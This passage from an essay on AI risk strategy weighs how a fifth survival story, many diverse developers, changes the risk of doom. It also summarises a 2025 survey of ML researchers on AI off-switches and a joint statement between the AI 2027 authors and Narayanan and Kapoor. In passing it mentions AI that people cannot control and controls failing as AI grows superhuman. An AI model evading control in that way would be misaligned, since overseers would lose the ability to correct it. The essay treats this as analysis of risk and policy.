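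The model also assumes that some systems will be aligned when others aren't. If every company trains its AI in similar ways, one hidden flaw could make all the systems misaligned, and having many of them would offer no protection. So the fifth story favours several developers that use different methods and have roughly equal computing power. It counts against merging all frontier research into one international project, and against rules so expensive that only one company can comply. Restraint, however, favours having few developers, because that makes a ban easier to negotiate and verify.

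Adding a fifth story with a 20% chance of success would cut the alignment fan's risk of doom from 21.6% to about 17.3%. Each percentage point added to another story's chance of success would then reduce the risk by a fifth less than before, so the order of priorities among those stories wouldn't change. But the fifth story can change whether a particular measure is worth supporting. Suppose a licensing law raises oversight's chance of success by three points but leaves so few developers that the fifth story's chance falls by five. The alignment fan would support this law if there were only four stories, but with the fifth included, the law raises the risk of doom slightly, to about 17.4%.

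### Whether beliefs predict priorities

All this assumes that what people believe about survival affects what they want done. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and said when they thought people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

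The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. Others expected AI to become an agent that people can't control, and favoured caution. Respondents disagreed sharply about the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their ratings averaged 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among people who wanted nobody ever to build AGI.

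Respondents who knew about scalable oversight were also less likely to agree that people could always turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short text on AI to read, their views hardly changed.

Only 87 people reached the survey's final part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Its questions were about when to build AGI, not which safety work to support. The survey shows that beliefs about control correlate with a preference for speed or caution, but it can't show whether people who expect alignment to succeed choose different safety work from people who put their hope in oversight. People's preferences could also shape their beliefs, if those who want AGI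 soon find it comfortable to believe in an off-switch.

Despite the clusters, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People with opposed views of AI may therefore support some of the same measures.

### What two opposing camps accept

A joint statement from November 2025 supports that idea. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about almost everything in the longer term. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of the pair's theses, including the claims that people can control AI without aligning it and can set "speculative" risks aside. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, discusses why it is hard to find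 a middle ground between the two views.

Yet Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement by both sides in the magazine Asterisk, list eleven points of agreement. Five are forecasts. AI will be a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people can do, and will stop being one if it reaches that level within a decade. It will soon match experts on most existing tests, may still fail at everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and will matter at least as much as the internet. The other six concern what to do:

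- Researchers have not solved alignment, so people should invest in it but also build controls that work without it.
- Current AI should not make important decisions or run critical systems by itself.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and report on their systems, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
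- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it.
- A secret, rapid increase in AI's capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Most of these points match measures that the table lists as helping in every story, including reporting and outside assessors, which each camp can support for its own reasons. The two sides still disagree about how long controls will last. *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which makes alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls will help manage AI's effects.

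The list contains no pause, licence or ban, and acting on its point about spreading AI through the economy could make a later ban harder. Eli Lifland, who signed the statement, now wants an American pause, the kind of extraordinary measure that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.
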